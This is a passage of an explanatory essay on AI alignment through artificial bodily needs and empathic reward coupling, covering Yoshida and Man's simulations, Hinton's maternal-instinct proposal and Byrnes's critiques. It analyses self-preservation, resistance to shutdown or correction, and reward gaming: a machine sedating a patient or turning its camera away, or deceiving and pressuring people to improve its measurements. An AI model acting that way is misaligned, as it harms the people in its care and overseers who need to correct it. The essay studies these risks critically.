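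The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, reviews progress since then and still treats embodiment as part of the task. Most of the practical work is on small animals. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain. Switching on the simulated neurons that taste sugar activated neurons that a real fly uses to start feeding. But each simulated neuron simply fired when its input passed a threshold, and the model had no variable for hunger. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a detailed physical model of a fly's body, with legs and wings but no gut. It learned by reinforcement to walk and fly much as real flies do.

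Models of human infants have a similar gap, since neither of the simulated bodies described here can starve. Jochen Triesch's group in Frankfurt developed MIMo, a simulated toddler with eyes, a sense of balance, movable joints and touch sensors all over its skin. A 2025 version grows from a newborn into a two-year-old. In 2016, a team that included Yasuo Kuniyoshi in Tokyo simulated a fetus in the womb with 2.6 million spiking neurons, and found that moving and touching itself helped its cortex learn a map of its body.

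BabyX, which Mark Sagar's laboratory at the University of Auckland developed in the 2010s, comes closer to having drives. It is an animated baby whose face responds to simulated levels of dopamine, oxytocin and stress hormones. If the person in front of the camera leaves, BabyX's stress level rises and it starts to cry. But its chemistry is simplified, and its designers chose how that chemistry responds when the baby is left alone. Medicine has much fuller models of human chemistry. Programs such as BioGears and Pulse calculate how blood pressure, breathing and blood chemistry change after an injury or a drug, so that medics can practise on virtual patients.

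An engineer could try to combine these models. The medical simulator would supply an energy level, which the hunger formula would turn into reward. Strong pressure on the toddler model's skin would count as pain, and a simulated heart rate could stand in for arousal. The predictors in Byrnes's circuit could then learn from these signals.

Nobody knows how strong to make each of these signals, such as how much a stubbed toe should count against a missed meal. Evolution set the strengths in people, but neuroscientists haven't worked them out by studying the hypothalamus. Some errors may not matter much, since people born without pain still grow up caring about others. But designers wouldn't know in advance which errors were harmless, because no one has studied a person whose drives were all slightly wrong.

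The body would also need a childhood. A simulation running a hundred times faster than life would get through eighteen years in about 66 days, but a human carer who took ten seconds to reach the cot would seem to the simulated infant to take nearly seventeen minutes. Even a very attentive parent would seem no more responsive than Harlow's cloth mother. The designers could slow the simulation down and wait, or simulate the carers too, perhaps with language models. It is unknown whether a learner would form an ordinary attachment to such parents, and the Romanian trial suggests that attachment matters a great deal.

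### Needs that suit a machine

In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots in Bristol, known as tortoises. They rolled towards moderate light and turned away from bright light. When a tortoise's battery ran low, bright light stopped repelling it, and it drove into a brightly lit hutch and recharged. This was a real need, tied to the machine's own upkeep, but the tortoise learned very little and had no concern for others.

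Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. A living thing has an overriding goal of its own, to stay alive, and they think an intelligent machine should have one too. They suggest building such machines from soft materials, drawing on work such as electronic skins that locate damage and materials that heal after a cut. They expect these machines to have something equivalent to feelings and to cope better with unfamiliar environments. The body could also be simulated. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) summarises the proposal in terms of "virtual bodies" that a machine must keep within a viable range.

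A machine that looks after itself may still not look after anyone else. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, argued that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise and perform feelings, and that this produces sociopathic behaviour. They want artificial agents that are vulnerable and share the feelings of others. Crable describes one way to build such agents, for which Damasio has received a US patent. Designers would give an AI internal variables that represent its "integrity" or "health". Undesired actions would upset the balance of these variables, and good actions would restore it.

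In that version, the designers decide which actions are good and connect them to the variable. The learner would respond the same way if they called the variable a score. Vulnerability adds something only if the machine's condition, like a person's, depends on the world in ways the designers haven't specified action by action.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose a way that care could come from that sort of vulnerability. They call an agent mortal if it can end up in a state from which it can never act again, with nobody to reset it. Their agent tries to avoid such states by maximising its empowerment, roughly the range of different futures its own actions can reliably bring about. For example, someone with savings and a working car has more empowerment than someone with neither, and a dead person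 has none. Other people can widen or narrow an agent's options, so an agent that plans far ahead has a reason to keep its partners well.

They add that an agent which is part of its world has no fixed boundary, and may come to treat whatever it can predict and coordinate with, including other agents, as part of itself. They list ways to test all this in simulation, such as blurring an agent's vision as its energy runs down, disabling one of its joints after damage, slowing its thinking when it overheats or wiping some of its memories at random.

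The theory explains well why an agent would look after a useful partner. It explains less well why an agent would look after the eleven families, who take food from the food bank and give the machine nothing it needs. The three-week-old who wakes her father at night is neither predictable nor good at coordinating, so an agent that extended itself to reliable partners would leave her out. An agent would probably also need partners less as it became more capable, so its care would be weakest when people most depended on it.

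Christov-Moore and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated agent and its pet as evidence that care can arise without being an explicit goal. The agent's only aim was to keep as many actions and situations open to itself as possible, yet it gave up some of its freedom so that the pet could move about more. But this happened when somebody had chosen to include the pet's states in the agent's representation of its own situation. The study they consider most relevant to care, by Yoshida and Man, led to much the same conclusion.

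### An agent with food and a partner without

Frans de Waal reported in 1997 that brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them has any. Yoshida and Man reduced this to a game for two simulated agents, a possessor that has food and a partner that has none and can't act. Each is either fed or hungry. A fed agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry at each step, and a hungry one stays hungry until it gets food. At each step, the possessor can either eat, which makes it fed, or pass the food, which makes the partner fed. If either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row, the game restarts.

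The possessor receives a reward when its drive falls, as in the hunger formula. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of it, training each 20 times.

| Condition | Can it see the partner's need? | Does the partner's need count in its own drive? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | It almost never passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | It almost never passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | It passed food often, whether or not the partner was hungry |
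| Full | Yes | Yes | It passed food mainly when the partner was hungry |

In the cognitive condition, the possessor had exact information about its partner's hunger and let it starve. Byrnes's torturer likewise has excellent information about her victim. When the partner's hunger was part of the possessor's own drive, the game usually lasted close to its limit of 2,000 steps. The affective agent achieved this without information about when its partner was hungry, by supplying more food than the partner needed.

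The choice is simple enough to work out by hand. In this game the drive is

D = −ln P

where P is a number the designers chose to represent how strongly the agent prefers a state. It is 0.95 for being fed and 0.05 for being hungry. The drive is therefore about 0.05 for a fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one, a difference of 2.94.

Suppose the possessor is fed and the partner is hungry. If the possessor eats, it stays fed and its drive is 0.05. If it passes the food, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry, which raises its expected drive by a tenth of 2.94, or about 0.29. Without coupling, the partner's hunger does not affect the possessor's drive, so eating is better by 0.29 however long the partner has gone without food. If the possessor is also hungry, eating is better by the full 2.94.

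Coupling changes the drive to

D = D possessor + w × D partner

where w is the weight on the partner's need, which Yoshida and Man set to 0.5. Passing the food still costs the possessor 0.29, but it also ends the partner's hunger, which saves half of 2.94, or about 1.47. The total drive comes to 1.55 if the possessor eats and 0.37 if it passes, so passing wins easily.

The same arithmetic explains why the full agent is selective. If its partner is already fed, the agent eats. Eating leaves the partner with a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry, which gives the agent an expected loss of half of 0.29, while passing gives it the whole 0.29. If both are hungry, the agent eats first (a loss of 1.55 against 3.02) and can feed its partner on the next turn. If the agent is fed and its partner is hungry, passing loses 0.1 × 2.94 and saves w × 2.94, so passing is better whenever w is more than 0.1.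 This calculation covers only one step, but the trained agents behaved the same way.

The formula rewards only improvements in the body, so a possessor that stays fed earns zero at every step and loses nothing when its partner starves and the game ends for both. It therefore has no self-interested reason to keep its partner alive. Christov-Moore and colleagues imagine an agent that values its own future options and would lose them all if its partner's death ended the game. Such an agent might have shared without any coupling. The experiment therefore shows that the hunger formula alone doesn't produce sharing, but it doesn't test their theory.

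### Carrying food across a grid

Yoshida and Man then made the partner harder to feed. In the grid version, the agents are on a line of five squares, with the partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right. The possessor has to pick up a meal, walk to the partner and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous number, as in the earlier hunger example. It falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with a meal. The game ends if either agent's energy goes above 1 or below −1.

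Sharing food takes the possessor little time. A meal lasts an agent about 33 steps. The possessor needs 10 steps to fetch a meal, deliver it and walk back, and another 2 to feed itself, so it could keep both agents alive with 21 steps to spare. Yet without coupling it didn't learn to deliver food, whether or not it could see its partner's energy, because deliveries brought it no reward.

In the third version, both agents can move around a two-dimensional field and find, eat and pass food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move. Each agent also has a 0.0005 probability per step of an accident, which sets its energy to −0.7 and leaves it immobile. Energy now falls by 0.001 a step, so the other agent has roughly 300 steps to bring food before the victim reaches −1 and the game ends. With coupling, the agents rescued each other. Yoshida and Man show one agent lying immobile until the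 other collects a food pellet and brings it over.

Without coupling, the agents never rescued each other, although either might need rescuing in future. They shared one neural network, so a habit of rescuing would have protected whichever agent had the next accident. They probably didn't learn this habit because the learning method scores an action by the reward the acting agent later receives, and helping a partner doesn't make the partner more likely to help later unless it already returns favours.

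The result doesn't seem to depend on one choice of numbers. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the study, described meals in the field that restored 0.3 of energy, three times as much as in the 2025 paper, and reported the same pattern. But all three worlds are tiny, and an agent with only two or five possible actions has few clever ways to avoid its obligations.

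### Reading a partner's face

In the experiments so far, the agent received its partner's hunger level directly from the simulation. Real creatures have to infer hunger from faces, voices and posture. So Yoshida and Man gave each agent an expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed network, identical in both agents, computed from the agent's energy level. The possessor observed its own expression and energy, and trained a decoder to infer the energy from the expression. Once the decoder was accurate, the possessor applied it to its partner's expression.

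This table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the grid, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, sees the partner's expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, sees the decoded energy level | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Full, sees the partner's expression | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
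| Full, sees the decoded energy level | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

A partner that started at the set point and got no food would last 333 steps. The cognitive agents' results are close to that, so they seem to have hardly fed their partners, however well they could read them.

Among the coupled agents, the two full versions survived less than half as long when the decoder was untrained. The affective agents also did worse on average, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. Even a decoder with random settings kept the partner alive well beyond 333 steps in the grid, which surprised Yoshida and Man. They suspect this has to do with energy being a continuous number there, since a random decoder didn't help in the simpler food-sharing game. Perhaps a random function of the partner's expression still rises and falls with its hunger often enough to be useful.

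The trained decoder is the part of the experiment most like the woman in the kitchen, who can tell what a burn is like because she has been burned. Such a method requires both agents to express their states in similar ways. The agent could read its partner because the same network produced both of their expressions, as if they belonged to one species.

### What a server could read in a hungry child

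Suppose the food bank's designers give their machine a real need for electricity and couple it to the people it serves. When its battery runs low, a light turns red, its processor slows down and a warning appears in a log. A decoder trained on these signs would learn to infer battery levels from lights and clock speeds, but it would not learn to recognize hunger in a thin child who has gone quiet in class.

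An AGI would know from its reading that the child is hungry, and could try to translate that hunger into its own terms. An obvious rule, comparing the fraction of its reserve that each has used, gives absurd results. If a person could survive for 30 days without food, a day without food uses a thirtieth of that reserve. For a server with a ten-minute battery, the equivalent is twenty seconds without mains power, a trivial interruption. The AGI would correctly judge how far the child was from dying but greatly underestimate how bad the day had been.

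Death would be even harder to reproduce in a machine. A server that loses power usually restarts with its files intact. Christov-Moore and colleagues define mortality so that nobody can reset the agent, but a company with an expensive AGI would want backups. A machine that had "died" and been restored several times might reasonably conclude that death is a minor inconvenience.

A simulated human body would help with both problems, and its similarity to a real one is its main advantage over an invented need. If the machine's simulated hunger made its simulated face fall and its simulated voice rise, a decoder trained on the machine itself would have some chance of working on a child. The machine could also learn how much a missed meal matters to a human. The designers would have to copy both human needs and human expressions accurately, because errors in the machine's own face would become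 errors in how it read other people's.

The coupling term is a bigger difficulty, and neither a human body nor a battery solves it. Yoshida and Man wrote w = 0.5 into the drive; the agents didn't discover it or come to feel it by getting to know a partner. They also decided that there was one partner and that the partner counted. With eleven families, a designer could give each family a weight of 0.5 or divide the 0.5 among them. Dividing it would give each family about 0.045, below the 0.1 at which passing food becomes worthwhile in the food-sharing game, so a machine playing that game would eat at every step while all eleven families went hungry.

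People seem to get such weights partly from experience, as with Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting, and partly from instincts such as a parent's. In the machine, they would be a line of code. The simulations suggest that, once that line exists, bodily need gives the machine a scale for measuring other people's trouble and sometimes a way of recognising it. But if a designer can already write the partner's hunger into the machine's reward, it isn't obvious that the machine needs any hunger of its own.

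An agent whose drive depends on a partner's facial expression might also learn to change the expression without meeting the partner's need. In the simulation, the partner's expression always matched its energy, so the agent could improve it only by providing food. But a real child can stop crying when given a sweet or a cartoon, so a machine whose drive fell whenever the child looked content could satisfy that drive with sweets and a tablet.

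### A machine that wants to stay switched on

On a cold evening, the electricity company asks the food bank to use less power. The building can run either the machine or the ovens, which are cooking dinner for sixty people. A machine with no needs would value its power supply only for the deliveries it makes possible. A machine built to Man and Damasio's design would want to stay on for its own sake, and it would be competing with the ovens for power.

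Byrnes's argument about an agent that wants to cure cancer shows that a machine without bodily needs can still have a reason to resist being switched off. But that agent might accept a shutdown if a better machine were ready to take over its research. An agent whose goal is its own survival would gain nothing from a good successor. Giving a machine needs would therefore make self-preservation, a motive that designers might otherwise be able to weaken, the basis of the whole system.

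Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction more readily because it shares some priorities with people. They also think an agent that has learned some losses are permanent will become cautious about drastic actions.

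The argument about caution is plausible for the agent's own losses. But a flood that destroyed a town wouldn't permanently damage a machine on a hill, and whether the machine was cautious on the town's behalf would depend on whether it already cared about the town. The argument about shared priorities is hopeful, but Christov-Moore and colleagues offer no experiment in which a vulnerable agent accepted being switched off. People share many priorities, yet they don't usually agree to die when asked. Crable makes the related point that threatening an AI with shutdown for bad behaviour could teach it to hide.

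Needs like hunger can be met, which should make a machine that has them safer. Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, argues that designers should prefer goals with a set point for this reason. A system rewarded for every box it delivers always has a reason to deliver another, while one rewarded for keeping its energy near a target has a reason to stop, because too much is as bad as too little. The hungry agent in the earlier example lost reward on its sixth meal. Pihlakas also wants agents to have several such goals at once, so that spending time pushing one too far means neglecting the others.

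An agent may keep seeking food even when it is full, however. Bostrom has pointed out that an AI told to make a million paper clips might never stop, because it could always become a little more certain that it had made a million. An agent that wanted only to stay fed could likewise keep working to make its supply more secure. Suppose a machine faces a 1 per cent chance of a power cut that would reduce its reward by 25 units, an expected loss of 0.25. A second battery that halved the risk would be worth 0.125, and a third that halved it again would be worth about 0.06. Each further battery would still be worth something, so the machine would stop adding them only if doing so used up something it valued. If each one reduced its reward by 0.1, it would add one extra battery and stop.

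Giving a machine several competing needs, as Pihlakas proposes, could discourage it from pursuing any one of them too far, since a machine that spent all day guarding its electricity would neglect the others. People are a mixed precedent, because most stop eating when they are full, but many keep accumulating money long after they could buy all the food they will ever want.

A short planning horizon would also limit hoarding. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, each reward counts for 0.99 as much as one a step earlier. A reward 500 steps away is worth less than 1 per cent of an immediate one, so a power cut that far off would barely affect an agent's choices. But Christov-Moore and colleagues rely on agents that plan over long periods, because only such agents have much reason to keep their partners well. Designers would therefore find it hard to lengthen the horizon to encourage care without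 also making stockpiling more worthwhile.

There is little direct evidence about whether set points restrain advanced systems. In 2025 Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models simple tasks, such as keeping a quantity near a target over a long series of steps. The models often did well for a while and then began pushing a single number up without limit, as if there were no target. These models had learned mainly from text and were following instructions, so the result is only weak evidence about an agent whose own reward falls when it overshoots. But it suggests that stating a limit is not enough to make a system stay within it.

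### Could it suffer?

An artificial need is useful because it makes some things bad for the machine. If that works too well, the machine may suffer. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, think they are already building something of this sort. Their agent lives in a very simple virtual world and has a simulated body with three needs that compete for its attention. It can't inspect its body directly, so at each moment it infers its most urgent need from a few sensory signals and chooses what to do. Its confidence in its plans rises and falls. When it gets things wrong, it moves closer to "death", and they write that this is "registered in the form of distressing feelings".

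The three needs are separate because Solms and colleagues argue that a creature can't simply add its needs together. Someone in a burning building who reduced the total by moving away from the flames might still suffocate. They think each need must matter in its own right, and that this is why heat and breathlessness feel different. A designer who accepted this argument would also want to keep other people's needs separate, whereas Yoshida and Man's coupled agent adds its partner's hunger to its own.

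Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would keep returning to a place where signals had once meant relief, even after the relief stopped coming. Zebrafish similarly return to the spot where experimenters gave them cocaine, and many scientists treat this as a sign that the fish feel pleasure. Solms and colleagues admit that this behaviour alone would prove little, since an agent with a faulty sensor would do the same. They argue from the mechanism instead. The agent's states are good or bad for it, differ in kind, compete for its attention and are available only from its own point of view, and they think such a system must feel something.

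The last step, from having these features to feeling pain, is the weak one. A designer could build all of them into a program of modest size, and many people would accept that description and still doubt that the program feels pain. On Carruthers's preferred theory, valence represents what is good or bad for a living creature, and this agent has only a number standing for a body. Solms and colleagues report that the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness is closely tied to being alive, but accepts that physical robots with real needs for energy and repair might be conscious. If he is right, Man and Damasio's soft robots would be more worrying than a simulated human infant, although the infant would look far more pitiable.

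In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium, lasting until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. In his account, a system can suffer if it is conscious, has a model of itself as a subject, has states that it experiences as bad, and can't recognise that its self-model is only a model. An agent with artificial needs has states that are bad for it by design. The agent that Solms and colleagues describe also can't look past its own model of its body, and they say their view of subjectivity is close to one Metzinger defended earlier.

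Metzinger worries especially about scale, because software is easy to copy. Yoshida and Man trained each agent in the grid for a million steps. If a partner without food lasts about 350 steps, a single training run of an uncoupled agent includes nearly 3,000 starvations, and 20 runs include more than 50,000. Nobody supposes that those partners felt anything, since each was just a decreasing number. But doing the same to a machine that could suffer would be an atrocity, even though it would look like ordinary laboratory work.

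Others who take the danger seriously prefer measures short of a ban. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), argues that regulation should go further than current systems seem to require, so that rules are in place before anybody builds a sentient machine. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas argued in 2025 that some research on conscious AI should be permitted, in careful stages, because people need to understand which systems can suffer to avoid hurting them. Their position is more practical than Metzinger's, since companies are likely to build complicated agents anyway, and a moratorium on studying consciousness would leave them guessing which ones can suffer. But it depends on researchers being able to tell when a stage has gone too far, and the disagreement over a three-need agent in a toy world suggests that they can't yet.

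A designer could keep an artificial need and remove its penalties, but the agent might still suffer. Adding the same amount to every reward usually leaves an agent's best choices unchanged, provided that its actions can't shorten or lengthen the run. Rewards between −5 and 5 could become rewards between 0 and 10, with no penalties. In 2015 Mayank Daswani and Jan Leike proposed that a reinforcement learner's happiness depends on how its rewards compare with what it expected. If so, an agent that expected 8 and got 3 would be as disappointed as one that expected 3 and got −2.

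Keeping the need satisfied at all times would be kinder, but under the hunger formula, a machine that was always comfortable would learn nothing from its body about hunger. Its designers would have to let it go hungry at least occasionally, without knowing whether it minded.

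## Writing concern for others directly into the reward function

A designer who doesn't want to build a machine that might suffer could leave out hunger. The food bank's machine would have no stomach and no battery to protect, and its reward would rise when the eleven families ate and fall when they didn't. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents shared food only when a partner's need counted in their own reward, so that link may be the one part a designer can't leave out.

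*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) similarly argues, using a theorem and a toy world, that a learner driven by reward alone won't develop concern for others unless its reward changes when their lives go better or worse. In the toy world, a learner could bring water to thirsty people or work on its own task. It could see who was thirsty, but only its own task earned reward. When Balogh reversed every label that marked an outcome as harmful or harmless, the learner's training stayed the same to the last digit. The theorem leaves open whether concern could come from richer training, such as learning from human writing.

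### Copying the human instincts

Byrnes's social-instinct path starts from the reward function that evolution gave humans, which makes many people kind at least some of the time. Researchers would work out the innate circuits behind human social feelings, remove the ones nobody wants in a machine, build the rest into an AGI and give it suitable experience. They would trust the AGI because they understood the process that had produced its values, even though they hadn't picked its goals.

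He contrasts this with what he calls controlled AGI, where designers choose a goal, such as inventing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and try to make the system pursue exactly that goal. He wants researchers to work on both, since nobody knows whether either is possible. He is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts because kind people exist, while there is no example of a controlled AGI in nature.

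Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to fully recover the human circuits. He thinks a realistic hope is to understand the fifth of the circuitry that accounts for four-fifths of social behaviour. That would be a great achievement, but the designers would have trouble knowing what the missing part did. It might cause blushing, or it might stop most people from hurting a stranger who annoys them.

Editing the circuits raises a similar problem. Nobody wants an AGI that is jealous or feels entitled to things. Byrnes first guessed that jealousy and schadenfreude come from a different circuit than compassion for friends, and said he would be surprised if the two overlapped much. If so, designers could turn the first circuit off and strengthen the second, perhaps beyond anything found in people. In his later theory, one circuit produces both sympathy and schadenfreude, depending on whether it is set to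 treat the other person as a friend or an enemy. Designers would then have to fix that setting, because removing the circuit would remove sympathy too.

Byrnes also worries that a sense of fairness may grow out of the same innate reactions as jealousy. A girl who is jealous of her brother's bigger slice of cake may, at thirty, protest that the next street gets fewer boxes from the food bank. If the second reaction grows out of the first, a machine without jealousy might see nothing wrong with one street getting twice as much as another. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this is true, but some evidence fits it. In 2015 Peter Blake and colleagues tested children in seven societies and found that in all of them, children came to refuse a split that gave them less than another child. Older children also refused a split that gave them more, but only in three of the societies. Objecting to one's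 own small share seems to come earlier and more reliably than objecting to someone else's, though this doesn't show that one turns into the other.

A reader of Byrnes's series doubted that a standard set of circuits exists to copy, because the systems behind these feelings probably differ between people in organisation and strength. Byrnes replied that the innate circuitry is essentially the same in everyone and that people's jealousy differs because their learned concepts and habits differ. But in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* he says that the wish to be liked varies a good deal between people and seems almost absent in some psychopaths. So even if everyone has the same circuits, the designers would still have to decide whose drive strengths to copy.

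### Raising it in a family

People who hear about this problem often suggest raising the AGI in a loving home. Byrnes answers that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, giving them affection and sensible boundaries from birth, and that some of those animals still mauled someone. In "Detached Lever Fallacy" (2008), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that human children with kind, firm parents grow up fairly kind because their genes make them respond that way. A machine would do the same only if somebody had designed it to, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be easier to program kindness directly than to program a tendency to become kind if treated well.

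David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly propose a more careful version in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017). They would first work out the human social drives and install them, then raise the system among people who care for it. Byrnes agrees that the drives should come first and suspects that such an upbringing would work, but he doubts that it is necessary or practical. If an AGI could think a thousand times faster than a person, it could get through twenty years of experience in a week, so a team that insisted on thousands of hours of live conversation would fall far behind one that didn't.

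He suggests letting the AGI learn social life mostly by watching people, since videos can run at any speed. The reader who doubted that people share a standard set of circuits objected that babies learn much better by interacting with people than by watching them. There is good evidence for this in at least one case. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues gave nine-month-old American babies twelve sessions with Mandarin speakers, either in person or on video. The babies who met the speakers in person learned to hear a Mandarin sound contrast that English lacks, while those who watched the same speakers on video learned nothing measurable. An AGI might not share this limitation, but nobody has built a brain-like learner to test it on.

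The same reader proposed a simulated world in which a young AGI could practise on artificial characters. The AGI might be rewarded for helping a character reach a goal and penalised for getting in the way. Byrnes thought this wasn't crazy, but he worried that badly programmed characters would teach odd lessons that failed with real people. For example, characters who are always grateful for help wouldn't teach the AGI that some people don't want it, such as an old man who wants to carry his own shopping.

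Byrnes thinks experience matters even when the drives are good. Humans share innate drives, yet people have at various times thought slavery acceptable. He takes this as a warning that an AGI with instincts copied from humans and a strange upbringing could also reach strange conclusions.

### A mother or a set of guardrails

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, presented a simpler version of the idea at a conference in Las Vegas. Fortune (2025) reports that he expects AI to become power-hungry enough to threaten people. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he thinks trying to keep such machines permanently subservient won't work. He wants to give them "maternal instincts" instead, because a baby can influence its mother even though she is more intelligent. He prefers this to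 an AI assistant because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

Hinton also argues, as Zhao (2025) reports, that a caring AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its instinct to care, as most mothers would refuse to switch off their feelings for a child even if doing so made life easier. This is plausible, and it resembles Byrnes's argument that an agent trying to cure cancer would protect that goal. But the argument applies just as well to a slightly wrong version of care. A machine that "cared" for people by keeping them calm and indoors would have the same reason to stop its designers from changing it.

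Hinton hasn't claimed to know how to build this. Balogh records that when he was asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really". In Toronto in spring 2026 he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. By the next Las Vegas conference, in August 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. PBS reported that Hinton said at the conference that people must make AIs care about us more than about themselves. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, quotes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel calling those agents "amoral", meaning that they were only trying to complete their goals. When Hinton repeated the proposal in Tenerife that October, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) pointed out that researchers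 still had no reliable method for it.

Some of the objections are to the word "maternal". Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether a maternal instinct exists, and TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and self-sacrificing. Replacing "maternal" with "parental" would answer most of these objections, since a father's care would serve Hinton's purpose equally well. TechCentral.ie also reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's argument that a mother's care depends on a chemistry and physiology that computers lack. He is right about how mothers come to care, but the proposal depends on whether a machine needs the same chemistry to act in the same way, and even male rats can learn to look after pups without a mother's physiology.

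Other critics object to the relationship itself. KVIA reported that at the 2025 conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said nobody should have to give up their dignity for a powerful tool. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, preferred building collaborative relationships between people and AIs to instilling values. Collaboration is attractive when each side needs the other, but the eleven families have nothing to offer the food bank's machine.

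Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of his own. LeCun has long argued for objective-driven AI, in which a system can act only to complete objectives that people give it, within limits built into its design. According to TechSpot, the two limits he considers essential are submission to humans and empathy. Under these he would put many simple rules, such as not swinging a robot arm that is holding a kitchen knife near people. The two men agree less than LeCun's reply implies, because Hinton thinks submission will fail.

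LeCun has at least said what a built-in drive for empathy might respond to. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes quotes his list of hard-wired drives, which includes feeling good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans to motivate empathy". A robot with only that drive would have a reason to leave grieving people for happy ones. It would also gain nothing from helping people whose joy it couldn't perceive.

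LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company building systems that predict the results of their actions and plan accordingly. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that it has raised $1.03 billion and hopes to work in robotics and health care, among other fields. Such a planner will need some drives or objectives, and what they respond to will matter a great deal in a hospital.

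### What the reward could read

The most obvious signal of distress is a person's face or voice, and a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, could learn to score both. But faces are a poor guide to feelings. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research in 2019 and found that people scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke. Programs can sometimes read faces better than people can, though they can't detect pain that a face doesn't show. In 2014 Marian Bartlett and colleagues trained a program to tell real pain from faked pain in videos of faces. It was right 85 per cent of the time, while people reached only 55 per cent even after training.

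Byrnes suggests using videos whose characters people have already labelled, and rewarding the AGI whenever it pays attention to a character labelled as happy, in the hope that it will come to want people to be happy. He admits that this sounds stupid. One problem is that the reward is for attending to happy people, so the AGI could as easily learn to avoid thinking about unhappy ones. Another is that an actor playing a sad character may be happy, so the labellers would have to decide whether to label the actor or the character, and the AGI would have to learn the difference.

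A measurement from the body looks more objective. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue that AI should learn from measured consequences in the world and rely less on people judging its actions in advance. If a user wanted to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. They would also count the user's own reports, such as how much a headache hurts, and adjust the reward function when the user was dissatisfied.

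Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a capable system trained this way would deceive or pressure people whenever that improved the measurements. He doesn't think the user's feedback would correct this, because the system could manipulate the feedback too. Even if the system didn't cheat, the measurements would miss much of what people feel. A frightened woman and a delighted one can both have a pulse of 120, and someone whose brother has just died may sleep eight hours and walk to work as usual.

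That leaves asking people how they are, which catches grief and headaches that no instrument does. It fails with babies, with animals and with the man on the ward whose stroke has taken his speech. It also fails with the many people who say they are fine. Balogh's toy world gives some idea of how much false reassurance a learner can take. His learner has a score from 0 to 1 for how acceptable an action is, and may take an action only if it scores at least 0.5. Leaving someone thirsty should score 0.2. Suppose a share f of the training signal comes from a voice that always scores it 1. The learned score settles at

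(1 − f) × 0.2 + f × 1

which reaches 0.5 when f is 0.375, and his trained network matched the prediction to within 0.003. If a hospital's machine learned the same way from patients' answers, it would start to treat neglect as acceptable once three patients in eight said "I'm fine" whatever had happened to them. Poisoning someone, which should score 0, becomes acceptable when f reaches half.

### One patient and three ways to earn the same reward

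Suppose a hospital gives its machine a classifier that reads distress from faces and voices on a scale from 0 to 1. The designers reuse the hunger formula, with the patient's distress reading in place of the machine's energy deficit:

r = 100 × (reading now − reading next)

A man with a dislocated shoulder arrives, groaning, and the reading is 0.8. Any action that brings it to 0 earns 80 points. The machine could find a doctor to put the shoulder back, order a sedative that slackens his face but does little for the pain, or turn its camera and microphone towards the wall. If each minute of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99, the quickest of these actions earns the most reward.

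| What the machine does | Minutes until the reading is 0 | Reward, counted from now | The man's shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets it treated | 30 | 59 | Back in place |
| Has him sedated | 5 | 76 | Still dislocated |
| Turns its camera to the wall | 1 | 79 | Still dislocated |

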